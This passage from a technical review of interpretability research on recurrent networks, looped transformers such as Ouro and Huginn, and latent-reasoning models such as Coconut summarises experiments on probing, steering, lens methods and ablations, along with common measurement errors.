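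Feedback also limited how long an edit lasted. When the researchers stopped imposing a poor plan, the network usually formed a better one and followed it, so a one-time edit might make the plan seem less important than it is.

The agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, even though every step reduces its reward. Taufeeque and colleagues call this pacing and argue that it gives the network time to improve its plan before an irreversible push. Most circles began in the first five steps of a level. The probe's F1 score (a measure of accuracy, where 100% is perfect) was 51% at the start of a circle, compared with 68% at comparable moments outside circles. After a circle began, the score rose by 0.96 percentage points per step, compared with 0.60 elsewhere.

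These figures are only correlations, so the researchers also gave the network extra time to compute without moving. Showing it the opening position for six extra steps removed about 75% of the early circles and raised the success rate by 4.7%. When they replaced individual circles with the same number of waiting steps, the agent then followed its original route for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels. A waiting step keeps the internal loop running but stops the loop through the game, so these experiments are good evidence that extra computation is the main benefit of pacing. Retraining also supported this explanation, although some circles may still be accidents. Networks retrained with a lower penalty for waiting waited more often, while the total number of steps they spent circling or waiting stayed about the same.

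Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found a simpler description of the plan. The network's hidden state has 96 channels, each a grid of numbers that covers the board. In 59 of them, which they call path channels, high values mark the squares that a box or the agent will leave in a particular direction. To remove only a channel's memory, they set its previous value to zero and let the network recompute it from the observation and the other channels. Doing this to all 59 path channels reduced the solve rate by 57.6%, while doing it to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. Removing the memory of a random 37 path channels still reduced the solve rate by 41.3%, so the larger number of path channels doesn't explain the difference.

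Editing the channels directly also worked better than editing through probes. Edits to the box channels changed the agent's action as intended in 86.3% of cases, and edits to the agent channels did so in 53.2%. The earlier probes had given some weight to channels that only correlated with the plan.

The plan grows through the network's kernels, small grids of weights that it applies at every square:

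1. Kernels that read the image activate a few squares next to the boxes and targets.
2. At each pass, plan extension kernels lengthen these paths, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. The weights for going straight are larger than those for turning.
3. Obstacles produce negative values. The extension kernels carry these back along the path and erase its last moves, which lets another path emerge.
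4. If two paths leave a square in different directions, the stronger one suppresses the weaker one.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested the last step by deleting the kernels that connect the "down" and "right" box channels. Two equally good paths then both stayed active. They also multiplied the extension kernels by 1.4, which stabilised longer paths and let a network trained on 10 × 10 boards solve a 40 × 40 level. They found the same kinds of kernels in four other networks trained from different random starting points. The account is incomplete because 21 channels had no clear meaning.

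Whether the network searches depends on the definition of search. The 2024 paper counted an algorithm as search only if it generates several plans, evaluates them and chooses the one with the highest value, and concluded with low confidence that the network does not search. The later work found competing paths and a mechanism that selects between them, but the strength of a path doesn't reflect its length or cost. Shorter paths tend to be selected because they connect a box to a target sooner, so the preference comes from the timing of the loop rather than an explicit comparison.

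### State-space models

State-space models such as Mamba are recurrent networks that process text without attention. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, write the core of each layer as two equations:

- s(t) = A(t) s(t−1) + B(t) x(t)
- y(t) = C(t) s(t) + D(t) x(t)

The state s has a fixed size however long the text is. In Mamba, the update depends on the input, so a layer can retain information about some tokens and gradually lose information about others. *Controllability Analysis of State Space-based Language Model* (2025) points out that researchers have no attention weights to inspect, because information passes implicitly through the state.

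The equations do make it easier to trace a change in the state through later steps, though. Once the layer's inputs are known, the update is linear in the state, so a change d in s(1) becomes exactly A(4) A(3) A(2) d in s(4). The change can't affect those inputs, which come from lower layers, until the model reads back a token it has generated.

*On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026) uses this structure to describe how a layer can store pairs of keys and values. For each pair, the layer adds the product of the value vector and the key vector to the state. Multiplying the state by a query returns a sum of the stored values, each weighted by how well its key matches the query. If the keys are perpendicular, a query that matches one key returns only that key's value. A state of fixed size can hold only a limited number of perpendicular keys, so values begin to interfere as more pairs are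 stored.

Some interpretability methods designed for transformers also work on recurrent networks. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* tested steering, the tuned lens and probes for hidden knowledge on the recurrent language models Mamba and RWKV, and Wang and Reid cite it as evidence that some of these methods transfer. Wang and Reid also adapted the Jacobian lens to read words from the recurrent state as well as from the residual stream, the hidden state that passes from layer to layer at each token. One version of their lens follows the recurrent state's influence only through the layer's current output, while another also includes its influence through the layer's later states.

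On Mamba-2, the version of the lens that includes later states recovered intermediate concepts better than the residual lens on all six types of task. In arithmetic with several operations, it scored 0.795 out of 1, while the residual lens scored 0.460. When the prompt asked about the U.S. state where the Space Needle stands, the version with later states ranked Seattle, which the prompt didn't mention, first from the end of "Needle" to the end of the prompt. In the residual stream, Seattle dropped out of the top 100 for part of that span. A researcher who looked only at the residual stream might wrongly conclude that the model no longer represented the concept.

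Reading a concept was easier than changing the model's reasoning about it. One steering method, applied to both the state and the residual stream, put a chosen word among Mamba-2's five most likely next tokens in 333 of 335 trials. On questions that required a further step, the steered models often output the new concept instead of the answer that follows from it. On Mamba-3, steering the state alone produced the right answer in 16 of 90 trials, and steering both the state and the residual stream never did.

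*Who Asks, Who Answers* (Zeng, Feng and Chen, 2026) reports a more successful intervention on hybrid models, which combine many recurrent layers with a few attention layers. The model read a list such as "cherry=steel, mango=wood" and then answered a question about one entry. For two questions about the same list, the researchers ran the model up to the second-to-last token, copied the recurrent state of three layers from one run to the other, and let the model read the final token. In Qwen3.5-9B, copying the state this one time made the model answer the other question in 99% of cases. Copying those layers' input at the final token instead never had this effect, so the state carried the information about which entry to look up.

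Removing the same layers' recurrent computation left the model's accuracy at 100%. The next attention layer's attention to the right entry fell from 0.83 to 0.06, but later attention layers recovered the answer. An ablation study that measured only accuracy would have missed the mechanism.

### Is an unrolled network feedforward?

Cognitive scientists disagree about whether the simple recurrent networks that Elman introduced are feedforward. Norris claimed in 1993 that they are, which would mean that anything they do is possible without feedback. For example, if people hear an unclear sound differently depending on the words before it, and a simple recurrent network reproduces this effect, then on Norris's view the effect doesn't require feedback in the brain.

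*Simple Recurrent Networks are Interactive* (2025) rejects this view. It argues that a feedforward network is by definition an acyclic graph, whereas the hidden units in a simple recurrent network connect back to hidden units after a one-step delay. Each new input therefore mixes with the results of earlier internal computation before it affects the output, which is what researchers normally mean by interaction.

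The disagreement is partly about which graph to use. The graph of units has a cycle, but the graph of events in a single run does not. The graph of events is the right one for activation patching, since the experimenter has to choose when to patch. But the absence of cycles in that graph doesn't show whether a process uses feedback, because even a brain full of feedback connections has an acyclic graph of events.

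Treating an unrolled recurrent network as an ordinary deep network also overlooks the fact that it uses the same weights at every step. In *A unified theory of feature learning in RNNs and DNNs*, Bauer, Fischer and colleagues identify this weight sharing as the only difference between the two. In their theory, it favours representations that stay coherent over time and lets the network learn sequences from fewer examples.

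Shared weights can also make an explanation much shorter. ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny models from the Alignment Research Center, includes a recurrent network with 432 parameters that finds the second-largest of ten numbers. Two of its 16 neurons, a and b, approximately follow these rules, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0:

- a(t+1) = ReLU(a(t) + b(t))
- b(t+1) = ReLU(x(t) − a(t) − b(t))

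Both neurons start at 0. For the inputs 3, 1 and 5, the pair (a, b) becomes (0, 3), then (3, 0), then (3, 2). The sum a + b is always the largest input so far, or 0 if every input has been negative. This follows by induction, because at each step a becomes the old sum and b becomes the amount by which the new input exceeds that sum, or 0 if it doesn't. This explanation covers sequences of any length, while a separate account of each node in the unrolled graph would grow with every step.

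The researchers worked out three more neurons in the same way, but most of the other 11 have denser connections that the method could not explain. Of the models in the collection, the largest that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters.

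## Transformers that run the same layers repeatedly

A recurrent network runs its loop once for each word or time step, while a looped transformer runs its loop several times for each token. Extra passes add computation without adding weights, so a small model can compete with larger ones. Zhu, Wang and colleagues report in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) that their Ouro models, with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, match ordinary transformers with 4 and 8 billion on most benchmarks. The other model that interpretability researchers often study is Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model that Geiping, McLeish and colleagues introduced in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025).

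### Ouro and Huginn

Ouro loops its entire stack of layers. The update is h(t+1) = M(h(t)), where M is the stack and h(0) contains the vectors for the text's tokens. The larger Ouro model has 48 layers and runs them four times, which gives 192 virtual layers. Ouro has no input injection, so the text enters only through h(0).

After every pass, Ouro's output head turns the hidden state into a prediction, and training penalises the errors of all four predictions. A small extra component, the exit gate, gives the probability λ(t) of stopping after pass t if the model has not stopped before. Suppose the gate's first three values are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. The probability of stopping at exactly the third pass is then 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36, and the probability of stopping by the third pass is 0.1 + 0.18 + 0.36 = 0.64. If the model stops once this cumulative probability reaches a threshold of 0.5, it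 stops after the third pass. Without a correction, training tends to push all the probability onto the last pass, because a pass with more probability gets more training, which improves its predictions and raises its probability further. Zhu and colleagues prevent this by adding a term that rewards spreading the probability across passes.

Huginn loops only its middle. Two layers called the prelude and two called the coda run once each, and a core of four layers runs repeatedly between them:

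- e = P(x), where the prelude P encodes the text x
- s(0) = random noise
- s(i) = R(e, s(i−1)), where R is the core
- output = C(s(r)), where C is the coda and r the number of passes

The core receives e on every pass. Geiping and colleagues compare this to gradient descent, which needs the data at every step, not only at the start. The random starting state is meant to make the final state independent of where the loop began. During training, they vary the number of passes, with an average of about 32. They compute the loss only on the final prediction and compute gradients through only the last eight passes. With 32 passes, Huginn has 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 virtual layers.

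Ouro and Huginn use exactly the same shared weights on every pass. The survey *Looped Transformers* (Le, Doan and colleagues, 2026) also describes relaxed sharing, where each pass adds its own small correction to the shared weights. The virtual layers of such a model don't compute exactly the same function, so results from Ouro and Huginn may not carry over.

### Where the loop settles

Blayney and colleagues ran four looped models for 128 passes on 256 maths problems and measured how far each layer's state was from its state on the last pass. Huginn, Parcae and a looped model that other researchers had converted from Llama settled quickly, but the smaller Ouro model kept drifting.

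When a loop settles, its layers usually settle at different points. In a loop of two layers where the first adds 1 and the second halves the result, a state of 1 becomes 2 after the first layer and 1 again after the second, so the layers' outputs stay at 2 and 1. Blayney and colleagues prove more generally that if a whole pass leaves a state unchanged, a pass starting at any other layer also leaves a state unchanged, though usually a different one. The settled model therefore repeats the same sequence of states on every pass. To check whether it has converged, a researcher must compare each layer's output with the same layer's output on the previous pass. Attention patterns settle along with the states, since the same weights compute them from nearly the same values.

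Almost every token in Huginn reached a fixed point. About 0.02% did something else, such as orbiting, and a long system prompt describing a persona raised this to 0.14%. The exact figures depend on thresholds that the researchers chose by eye.

Huginn's spectral radius is 0.24, even lower than the values near 0.5 in the converted models. But the linear equation behind these figures doesn't describe Huginn or Ouro, because both rescale the hidden state as part of each pass. The spectral radius therefore can't explain why Huginn settles, and the analysis gives no reason why Ouro doesn't.

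Two experiments give better evidence about the causes. In 12-layer models with random weights, every version without input injection was unstable. With injection, most versions were stable, but the one that normalised its states as Ouro does was not. Blayney and colleagues also trained small Parcae models in which a single number, ρ, replaced the matrix A that carries the state from pass to pass. Training used at most 16 passes. The model with ρ = 0.25 behaved consistently up to 128 passes, while the model with ρ = 1 had hidden states that kept growing and predictions that got worse beyond the trained range. Because little else differed between these models, this is fairly strong evidence that stability lets a model use more passes than it was trained on. In Ouro, the layers' attention behaviour changes after the usual four passes, so an explanation of those four may not hold for a fifth.

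### The Jacobian lens

Knowing that a state has settled doesn't reveal what it represents. The Jacobian lens translates a hidden state into words by way of its effect on later layers. For a source layer v and a later target layer t, it is the matrix

J = average of ∂h(t)/∂h(v),

with the average taken over many texts. To read a state, the researcher multiplies it by J and applies the model's output head, which gives a score for every token. The same matrix also supplies a direction d in the source layer for any chosen token, so that moving the state along d raises that token's score. A researcher can add a concept by adding a multiple of d, remove it with h − (h·d)d, or swap two concepts by exchanging their directions.

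The averaging can hide real effects. Suppose raising a value by 1 raises a later value by 1 on half the texts and lowers it by 1 on the others. The average effect is 0, although the first value affects the later one on every text. The lens also misses a concept that the model stores for later use, because it measures only influence on the target.

Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, fitted the lens to the larger Ouro model, to Huginn with 16 passes, and to Qwen3.6-27B, an ordinary transformer with 64 layers. They proceeded as follows:

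1. Unroll the loop and number the virtual layers. Counting from 0, layer 5 on pass 2 of Ouro is virtual layer 2 × 48 + 5 = 101.
2. Run the model on 1,000 texts of 128 tokens and record the state at every virtual layer separately.
3. Compute the gradient of the target state with respect to each earlier state, and average over the texts.
4. Repeat with other targets.

When Wang and Reid aimed a lens at Ouro's final state, they found only punctuation in the first three passes, which made those passes look empty. When they instead aimed lenses at the end of each pass, they found meaningful words from the second pass on. In Huginn, a lens worked only on states within one or two passes before its target. They therefore used a family of lenses and read each state through one whose target was close enough. They checked the lenses by editing states along the lenses' directions and testing whether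 the answers changed as predicted.

### What crosses from one pass to the next

One prompt was "The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is". On Ouro's first pass, the lens showed words such as "boots" and "footwear". On the second it showed "Italy", which does not occur in the prompt, and "Italy" stayed readable on the third and fourth. Easier answers took fewer passes. "Paris" was the top word by the end of the first pass for a question about the Eiffel Tower's country, while the answer to 47 + 38 settled only on the fourth. Over ordinary text, the prediction after three passes matched the final one for 92% of tokens.

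Ouro's representation of "Italy" changed form between the second pass and the third. Both passes represented the concept, but a lens from the middle of the second to the middle of the third did not carry it over. In Qwen, a lens carried the concept across 39 layers. Wang and Reid trace the difference to Ouro's training, which requires the state at the end of every pass to be readable by the output head. Each pass converts its conclusions into a form close to the next token, and the next pass converts them back. Blayney and colleagues had already seen signs of this conversion with the logit lens. They found that early layers on Ouro's later passes move the state away from the format of a next-token prediction.

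Wang and Reid say that the boundary destroys the concept and the next pass derives it again. Their measurements fit that account but don't show that the information itself disappears, because an average linear map can't capture a nonlinear conversion. Ouro receives the text only once, so whatever the third pass uses to recover "Italy" must have crossed the boundary in the hidden states in some form.

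Huginn has no such conversion between passes. For the prompt "The capital city of the country famous for sushi is", the answer "Tokyo" became readable on the second or third pass and stayed readable until the last. Later experiments on the injected input showed that this persistence was not memory.

### Edits that later passes undo

Wang and Reid next swapped concepts in the middle of a computation, such as one country for another, and counted how often the answer changed to fit the new concept. In separate experiments, they removed either one lens direction or the ten that best reconstructed the state, and counted how many correct answers stayed correct. The table shows how the results depended on where they made the edit. In Huginn, a window is the series of passes just before a lens's target.

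| Model and place of the edit | Swaps that changed the answer | Answers kept without one direction | Answers kept without ten directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro, passes 2 to 4 | 73 of 192 (38%) | 30 of 42 | 0 of 42 |
| Ouro, pass 2 only | 40 of 192 (21%) | 42 of 42 | 6 of 42 |
| Ouro, pass 4 only | 48 of 192 (25%) | 32 of 42 | 0 of 42 |
| Huginn, last three windows | 25 of 192 (13%) | 17 of 28 | 1 of 28 |
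| Huginn, last window only | 25 of 192 (13%) | 17 of 28 | 0 of 28 |
| Huginn, second-to-last window only | 5 of 192 (3%) | 28 of 28 | 27 of 28 |

In Ouro, a sustained swap worked better than a one-time swap, which failed differently depending on the pass. When a swap on the second pass failed, later passes undid the edit. The new answer typically ranked 7th among all tokens at the end of the second pass but fell to 44th by the end of the fourth, while the original answer returned to first place. A swap on the fourth pass has no later pass to undo it, but by then the original answer was already in first place, and in the failed trials the new one only reached 11th. Strengthening the swap did not have the same benefit as sustaining it, and doubling the strength on all three passes reduced the success rate to 7%.

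In Ouro, country swaps worked in 31 of 48 trials when only the second pass was edited, against 33 when all three were. Wang and Reid's conclusion that an edit must span every remaining pass is therefore too strong for some kinds of concept. Most of the gain from the longer edit came from months, which rose from 0 to 16, and animals, which rose from 9 to 24. Number swaps never worked. Months may be harder to swap than countries because their lens directions are more alike, but that would not explain the result for animals, whose directions are about as distinct as those for countries.

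Removal experiments that test one pass at a time can wrongly suggest that the model doesn't need a concept on that pass. Removing a single direction on the second pass changed none of Ouro's 42 correct answers, but removing ten directions on the same pass left only 6 intact. By comparison, removing ten random token directions on all three passes left 37 intact. The later passes could apparently compensate for the loss of one direction but not ten.

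In Huginn, editing only the last window produced as many successful swaps as editing all three, both overall and within each category. Editing the second-to-last window had almost no effect, because several more passes followed and the lens direction had little meaning that far from its target. Huginn's low success rate of 13% should be interpreted with caution, since the model answered only 28 of the 64 unedited questions correctly.

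A model's ability to name an edited concept is a poor measure of what the edit did. When Wang and Reid replaced a concept that Huginn was about to name, the new concept appeared among the model's top five words in 124 of 126 trials. When they added a concept that Huginn had not been computing, the model named it in none of 97 attempts, although the strongest edit moved the concept's median rank from about 40,700 to 16,300. Ouro named the added concept first in 31% of cases.

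### Memory or recomputation

"Tokyo" could stay readable in Huginn because the state stores it from pass to pass, or because each pass works it out again from the injected text. Wang and Reid distinguished these possibilities by changing the injected encoding e partway through a run and leaving the state alone. If the state stored "Tokyo", a late change to e should have little effect.

When they first weakened the injection to a quarter of its normal strength or less, none of eight prompts produced the original next token, even if they weakened it only for the last four of the 16 passes. When they removed the injection completely after eight passes, the answer's median rank went from 11 to 2,749 within one pass, and then to about 40,000, which is close to chance. This is strong evidence that Huginn needs the input throughout, but weaker evidence against storage, because the core had never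 run without its input in training and might fail for that reason alone.

The second test avoids this problem by replacing e with the encoding of another prompt of the same length that differed in one word. The researchers used three pairs of prompts, swapped each pair in both directions, and varied the pass at which the swap began. The output changed to the new prompt's answer in all 30 configurations, including those where the swap began at pass 12. The old answer faded within about two passes, and the new one ranked close to first within about four.

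The loop h(t+1) = 0.5 h(t) + x behaves the same way. With x = 1 it settles at 2. If x changes to 3 after any number of passes, the state moves toward 6 and retains less of its past with each pass. Someone reading the state before the change might take the steady 2 for a stored value, when the input was maintaining it. Huginn's designers wanted a loop that forgets its starting state, and as a result it also forgets the old prompt. If each pass kept 24% of a disturbance, as the spectral radius suggests, 6% would be left after two passes. This fits the measured memory, but the linear analysis doesn't hold for Huginn, so the agreement could be a coincidence.

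The swap shows that the input overrides the state when the two conflict. It doesn't show whether the state could hold a concept without input if the model had been trained for that. Wang and Reid point out that Ouro and Huginn differ in injection, supervision and training, so only new models trained for the comparison could show which difference matters. Patching Huginn's state is difficult in practice because the model injects the unedited text again on the next pass, which pulls the state back.

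### Measurement errors that raise no warning

Loops also cause errors in the measuring software, and Wang and Reid list several that produce plausible numbers without an error message. The simplest arises because standard tools attach a recorder to a layer and store its output each time the layer runs. In Ouro every layer runs four times, so each pass overwrites the previous output and only the fourth remains. To a researcher who believes the recording comes from the first pass, the answer will seem to appear suspiciously early. Wang and Reid gave every virtual layer its own recorder, which runs only on its assigned pass.

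Another error makes the early passes seem to have no effect on the output. Huginn's code can run some passes with gradient tracking and others without it. If the user specifies the number of passes as a single number, the code runs all of them without tracking, and every gradient through the loop is exactly zero. Gradient checkpointing causes a related problem. It saves memory by running layers a second time while computing gradients, and the recorders count these extra runs as new passes, so their count is wrong.

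Huginn's random starting state causes a subtler error. Two runs on the same text start from different noise, so the difference between a patched and an unpatched run reflects both the patch and the change in noise. Fixing the random seed prevents this. Wang and Reid also checked that repeated runs agreed exactly, that each pass produced different activations, that gradients were nonzero on every pass, and that the last virtual layer reproduced the model's own output.

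Even with correct recordings, the choice of lenses can create a trend that isn't in the model. Wang and Reid counted how many concept words they could read at each of Huginn's virtual layers. With lenses aimed at passes 4, 8, 12 and 16, the count rose with depth, and 32 of the layers showed no concept words. The count rose because later layers were on average closer to the target of the lens that read them, and lenses read better at short range. This rise could be mistaken for concepts building up from pass to pass. After they added 12 more lenses, so that every pass was a target, the count was roughly flat through the middle of the run.

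Blayney and colleagues found that cosine similarity, a common measure of convergence, can also make a model seem to settle when it hasn't. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. In some of their models without input injection, the state grew without limit, and its direction changed less with each pass. A vector that moves from (1, 0) to (1, 1) turns by 45 degrees, but one that moves from (1, 100) to (1, 101) hardly turns, although both moves have the same length. Researchers should therefore also measure the distance between states.

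### One set of weights, several algorithms

If every pass uses the same weights, we might expect every pass to do the same thing, and Huginn's lenses seem to confirm this. Wang and Reid compared the lenses aimed at passes 8 and 12, matching layers at the same distance from their targets, and found a cosine similarity of 0.9991. When they shifted one set by a single pass, the similarity fell to 0.43. Ouro's lenses for different passes were also alike, with an average similarity of 0.885.

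Small models trained on puzzles suggest the opposite. In *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026) trained looped transformers to follow arrows between the nodes of a graph and name the node reached after eight steps. They scored only the final answer during training. When they applied the output head after every pass, the predicted node moved about one step per pass for some inputs and about two for others, then stayed at the answer.

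To test whether the state controls how many steps the model advances per pass, the researchers froze the weights and inserted a learned linear map before one additional pass. The map changed each token's state separately, so it couldn't look up the next node in the graph by itself. One map made the next pass advance by one step in 99.6% of cases, compared with 48.2% without it. Another made the same layers advance by two steps in 98.2% of cases. The choice between one and two steps depended largely on attention. Copying the attention patterns of a two-step run into a one-step run raised the share of two-step answers from 0.1% to 65.9%.

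The maps could push a model into states it would never reach unaided, so these experiments show what the weights can do but not what they usually do. How well the maps worked depended on how the model was trained. In models trained to name the right node after every pass, a map could produce one step in 100% of cases but two steps in only 13.2%. In models trained only on the final answer, the figures were 66.5% and 50.5%.

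Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Loop*, found that the number of passes also affects the speed. They trained probes to detect each node along an eight-step walk. A model with four layers and eight passes mostly took about one step per pass, whereas one with eight layers and four passes took several. The model also relied on these states. Copying in the state from a run with a different starting node made the model finish that run's walk. In two of the three trained models, this worked every time when the copy was made after the second pass.

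These findings are compatible with the near-identical lenses. All passes apply the same function, but the state is part of its input, so the function can do different things on different passes. The lens also averages over texts. If a loop's first pass doubles some quantity on half the texts and erases it on the rest, and its second pass does the reverse, the average multiplier is 1 on both passes. The lenses are then identical, even though the two passes did different things to every text.

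Another of Wang and Reid's measurements can reveal this kind of hidden variation. It compares the product of two lenses with a single lens fitted across the whole distance. In the example, the two passes together multiply the quantity by 2 × 0 = 0 on every text, but the product of their lenses is 1. For Ouro, the product and the single lens pointed in nearly the same direction, with cosine similarities from 0.94 to 1.00. For Huginn, the similarities ranged from 0.25 to 0.84. Huginn's layers therefore act differently on different texts in ways that the average hides, though this doesn't establish that they act differently between passes on the same text.

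Another, simpler reason is that Huginn's state has largely settled by the eighth pass, so passes 8 and 12 receive nearly the same state and should behave alike, whereas the puzzle models changed speed before they had reached their answers. A researcher can reasonably fit a lens on one of Huginn's passes and use it on another, but a circuit found on the second pass of one prompt still needs a separate test on the seventh pass.

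### Whether the intermediate steps are readable

Looped models might reason step by step in their hidden state, as people do on paper. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for such steps in Huginn by giving it problems like (9 + 8) × 2 and instructing it to answer immediately. They read the hidden states with the logit lens and with a coda lens, which first passes the state through the model's final two layers.

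The readings depended heavily on the layer. After the fourth core layer, the logit lens produced words such as "friendships" and "impulse", while the coda lens found digits in the same state. After the first core layer, the logit lens found digits and the coda lens produced words such as "answer" and "clarification". A graph of either lens's readings across all virtual layers therefore rises and falls on every pass, and at least part of that variation comes from the lens.

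For the main test, Lu and colleagues used 67 problems that Huginn had answered correctly and applied each lens at the layer where it worked best. In 2 × 3 + 1, a model that works in steps should represent 6 before 7. Instead, both numbers rose together in the lens rankings during the early passes, with the final answer generally ahead. Around the sixth pass, the order reversed in most examples, and Lu and colleagues did not explain why. More passes also helped little on harder problems. Accuracy on school maths questions rose from 3.1% with four passes to 4.9% with 32 and then levelled off, whereas written reasoning raised it to at least 24.9%.

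The early appearance of "Tokyo" doesn't contradict this, because "Tokyo" is the final answer, not a step towards it. On a version of the boot riddle, Wang and Reid found almost no trace of Italy in Huginn, and the model wrongly gave the euro as the country's currency before 2002.

Sesodia and colleagues suggest that the negative result may be partly due to the method used to read the model's internal states. In their own models, probes detected the intermediate nodes in most training runs, but the logit lens followed the whole walk in only one run for each number of passes. The rest may be due to training, since Huginn learned from general text with a varying number of passes, while the puzzle models had a fixed number and a task with a definite node at every step. Lu and colleagues trained no probes and patched no activations, so their result is evidence against steps that an output head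 can read, but much weaker evidence about steps in any other format.

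## Models that feed hidden vectors back as input

*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduced Coconut so that a model could work on a problem without expressing every step in words. Coconut adds a new position for each reasoning step and puts a hidden vector there instead of a word, whereas a looped transformer reruns its layers at the same position in the text.

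### How the loop works

Coconut skips the choice of a word for a fixed number of latent steps, six in most of the experiments below. After a marker that opens the latent phase, the model's inputs are

e(x₁), …, e(xᵢ), hᵢ, hᵢ₊₁, …, hₜ₋₁

where e(x) is a word's input vector and h is the last hidden vector at a position. Each h passes through all the layers and produces the next one. A second marker ends the phase, and the model writes its answer.

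Information also travels between steps through attention. Each position produces keys and values at every layer, which the software stores in a cache and attention reads at later positions. Step 5 can therefore use information from step 2 directly, as well as through steps 3 and 4.

Training starts with written reasoning and replaces it with latent steps in stages, starting from the beginning of the solution. It penalises only errors in the remaining text, so a latent vector need not represent the step it replaced. CODI, a successor, trains written and latent reasoning side by side and aligns their hidden states at a key token.

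### What the analyst loses

Hao and colleagues leave the next-word probabilities undefined during the latent phase because they don't intend the vectors to be translated into language. An analyst can still apply the output head to a vector, but the model doesn't use the resulting words. The latent phase also involves no random sampling, so the same question always gives the same latent vectors. An analyst therefore can't resample a step to see what else the model might have produced, as they can with written reasoning.

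Hidden vectors are also harder to edit than words. If an analyst replaces a word, the model still receives a word from its vocabulary. But if the analyst replaces a hidden vector with zeros, or with a point halfway between two other vectors, the new vector may be unlike any the model produces. The answer may then change because the input is unusual, even if the original vector held nothing important.

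The choice of replacement can reverse the conclusion about whether a model uses the content of its hidden vectors. *CALR* (Wei, Jiang et al., 2026) tested two models that learned their latent steps from images of written solutions. One of them, RoT, solved 43% of problems. Deleting its vectors, or replacing them with random ones of the same magnitude, reduced this to 1%. On their own, these results would suggest that the vectors carry the reasoning. But accuracy was 42% with vectors from a different problem and 43% with constant vectors, so RoT needed familiar-looking vectors in those positions, but their content hardly mattered. In the other model, DLR-SFT, a decoder could recover intermediate reasoning from the vectors, yet deleting them only reduced accuracy from 53% to 51%.

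Removing a step tests whether the model depends on having anything in that position, while swapping in the step from another problem tests whether it depends on content specific to the original problem. Decoding a step doesn't test either kind of dependence.

### Apparent search in logic puzzles

Hao and colleagues' best-known evidence comes from ProsQA, a set of puzzles with many invented facts such as "Every bompus is a wumpus". The model must follow a chain of these facts to decide which category someone belongs to. They interrupted the latent phase, made the model continue in words, and recorded the probability of each category it might name first. In one puzzle, "lempus" was the most likely after one latent step, at 0.33, but after two steps "rorpus", on a different branch, had a probability of 0.87. They interpreted this as breadth-first search, which explores several branches at once.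 Coconut solved 97.0% of the puzzles, compared with 77.5% for written reasoning.

Their own control experiments cast doubt on this interpretation. A model that went through the same training stages with a fixed "pause" token in place of each latent vector solved 96.6% of the problems, and one with no latent steps solved 95.5%. A model trained only on questions and answers solved 76.7%. Most of the gain therefore came from the training stages.

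Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) reached the same conclusion in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* by ending the latent phase early. They used Coconut and CODI models built on GPT-2 small and on Llama-3.2-1B, which has about ten times as many parameters. On ProsQA and a similar dataset, these models rarely needed any latent steps to reach their usual answer, while models that reason in writing needed 47% to 98% of their steps. They also found that the leading category after the first latent step was usually the model's final answer, which looks more like an early decision than a search.

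In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) then looked for the search pattern in a pause-token model, which feeds no vector back. They still found rising probability on the correct branch and a narrowing spread. In GPT-2, changing the order of the training stages reversed the pattern even though the feedback remained. The pattern is therefore poor evidence of what the loop does. Search may still occur in other models, since Dilgren and Wiegreffe cite work in which small models trained from scratch explored several branches while fine-tuned ones did not.

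### Readable arithmetic

Results on arithmetic are more encouraging. One problem in Dilgren and Wiegreffe's test set asks how long Carmen spent on 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each. Applying the output head to Coconut's latent vectors gave 30, then 40, then 70 as the top numbers, the order in which they would appear in a written solution.

To check this at scale, they kept the ten highest-ranked words for each vector and searched backwards from the answer for a complete, correct solution. In the GPT-2 Coconut model, they found one for 65% of correctly answered problems, or 93% if the search could also use numbers from the question. For the other three models, they found one for 65% to 71% with numbers from the question, but only 8% to 17% without them. When they searched for solutions to other problems, they found them only 2% to 8% of the time, so the method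 does not find just any solution.

Another method, which doesn't require a known solution, starts with a guess about which calculation a vector represents, then changes a number in the question and checks whether the decoded result changes to match. For example, changing 3 crosswords to 4 should change Carmen's 30 to 40. In the GPT-2 Coconut model, 67% of correct answers had a solution in which every step passed three such checks. These checks show how the question affects the vector, but not how the vector affects the rest of the computation, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe don't claim that the model uses the decoded steps. They do cite earlier activation patching on CODI, which indicated that the model needed the intermediate results at its third and fifth latent steps.

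Aswal and colleagues decoded correct intermediate numbers from their pause-token model more often than from CODI. Readable numbers therefore don't require a feedback loop. The pause-token model may use these numbers, because its accuracy fell five percentage points when the researchers removed its pause positions.

Different ways of reading the same vectors can also give different results. In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) studied yes-or-no questions on which repeated runs gave both answers. At each latent step they recorded the probability of the less likely answer, which is low when one answer is strongly favoured. This probability was low from the start in the model's normal output, but a separate probe gave higher values until the last step. The vectors may keep information about an answer that the output already disfavours, but neither measurement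 shows whether that information affects anything.

### Removing and transplanting steps

Aswal and colleagues removed all the latent steps from their GPT-2 models, with the following effects on accuracy.

| Model | Logic puzzles | Steps removed | Arithmetic | Steps removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| Coconut, mixed training stages | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |
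| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |
| Pause tokens, no feedback | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |

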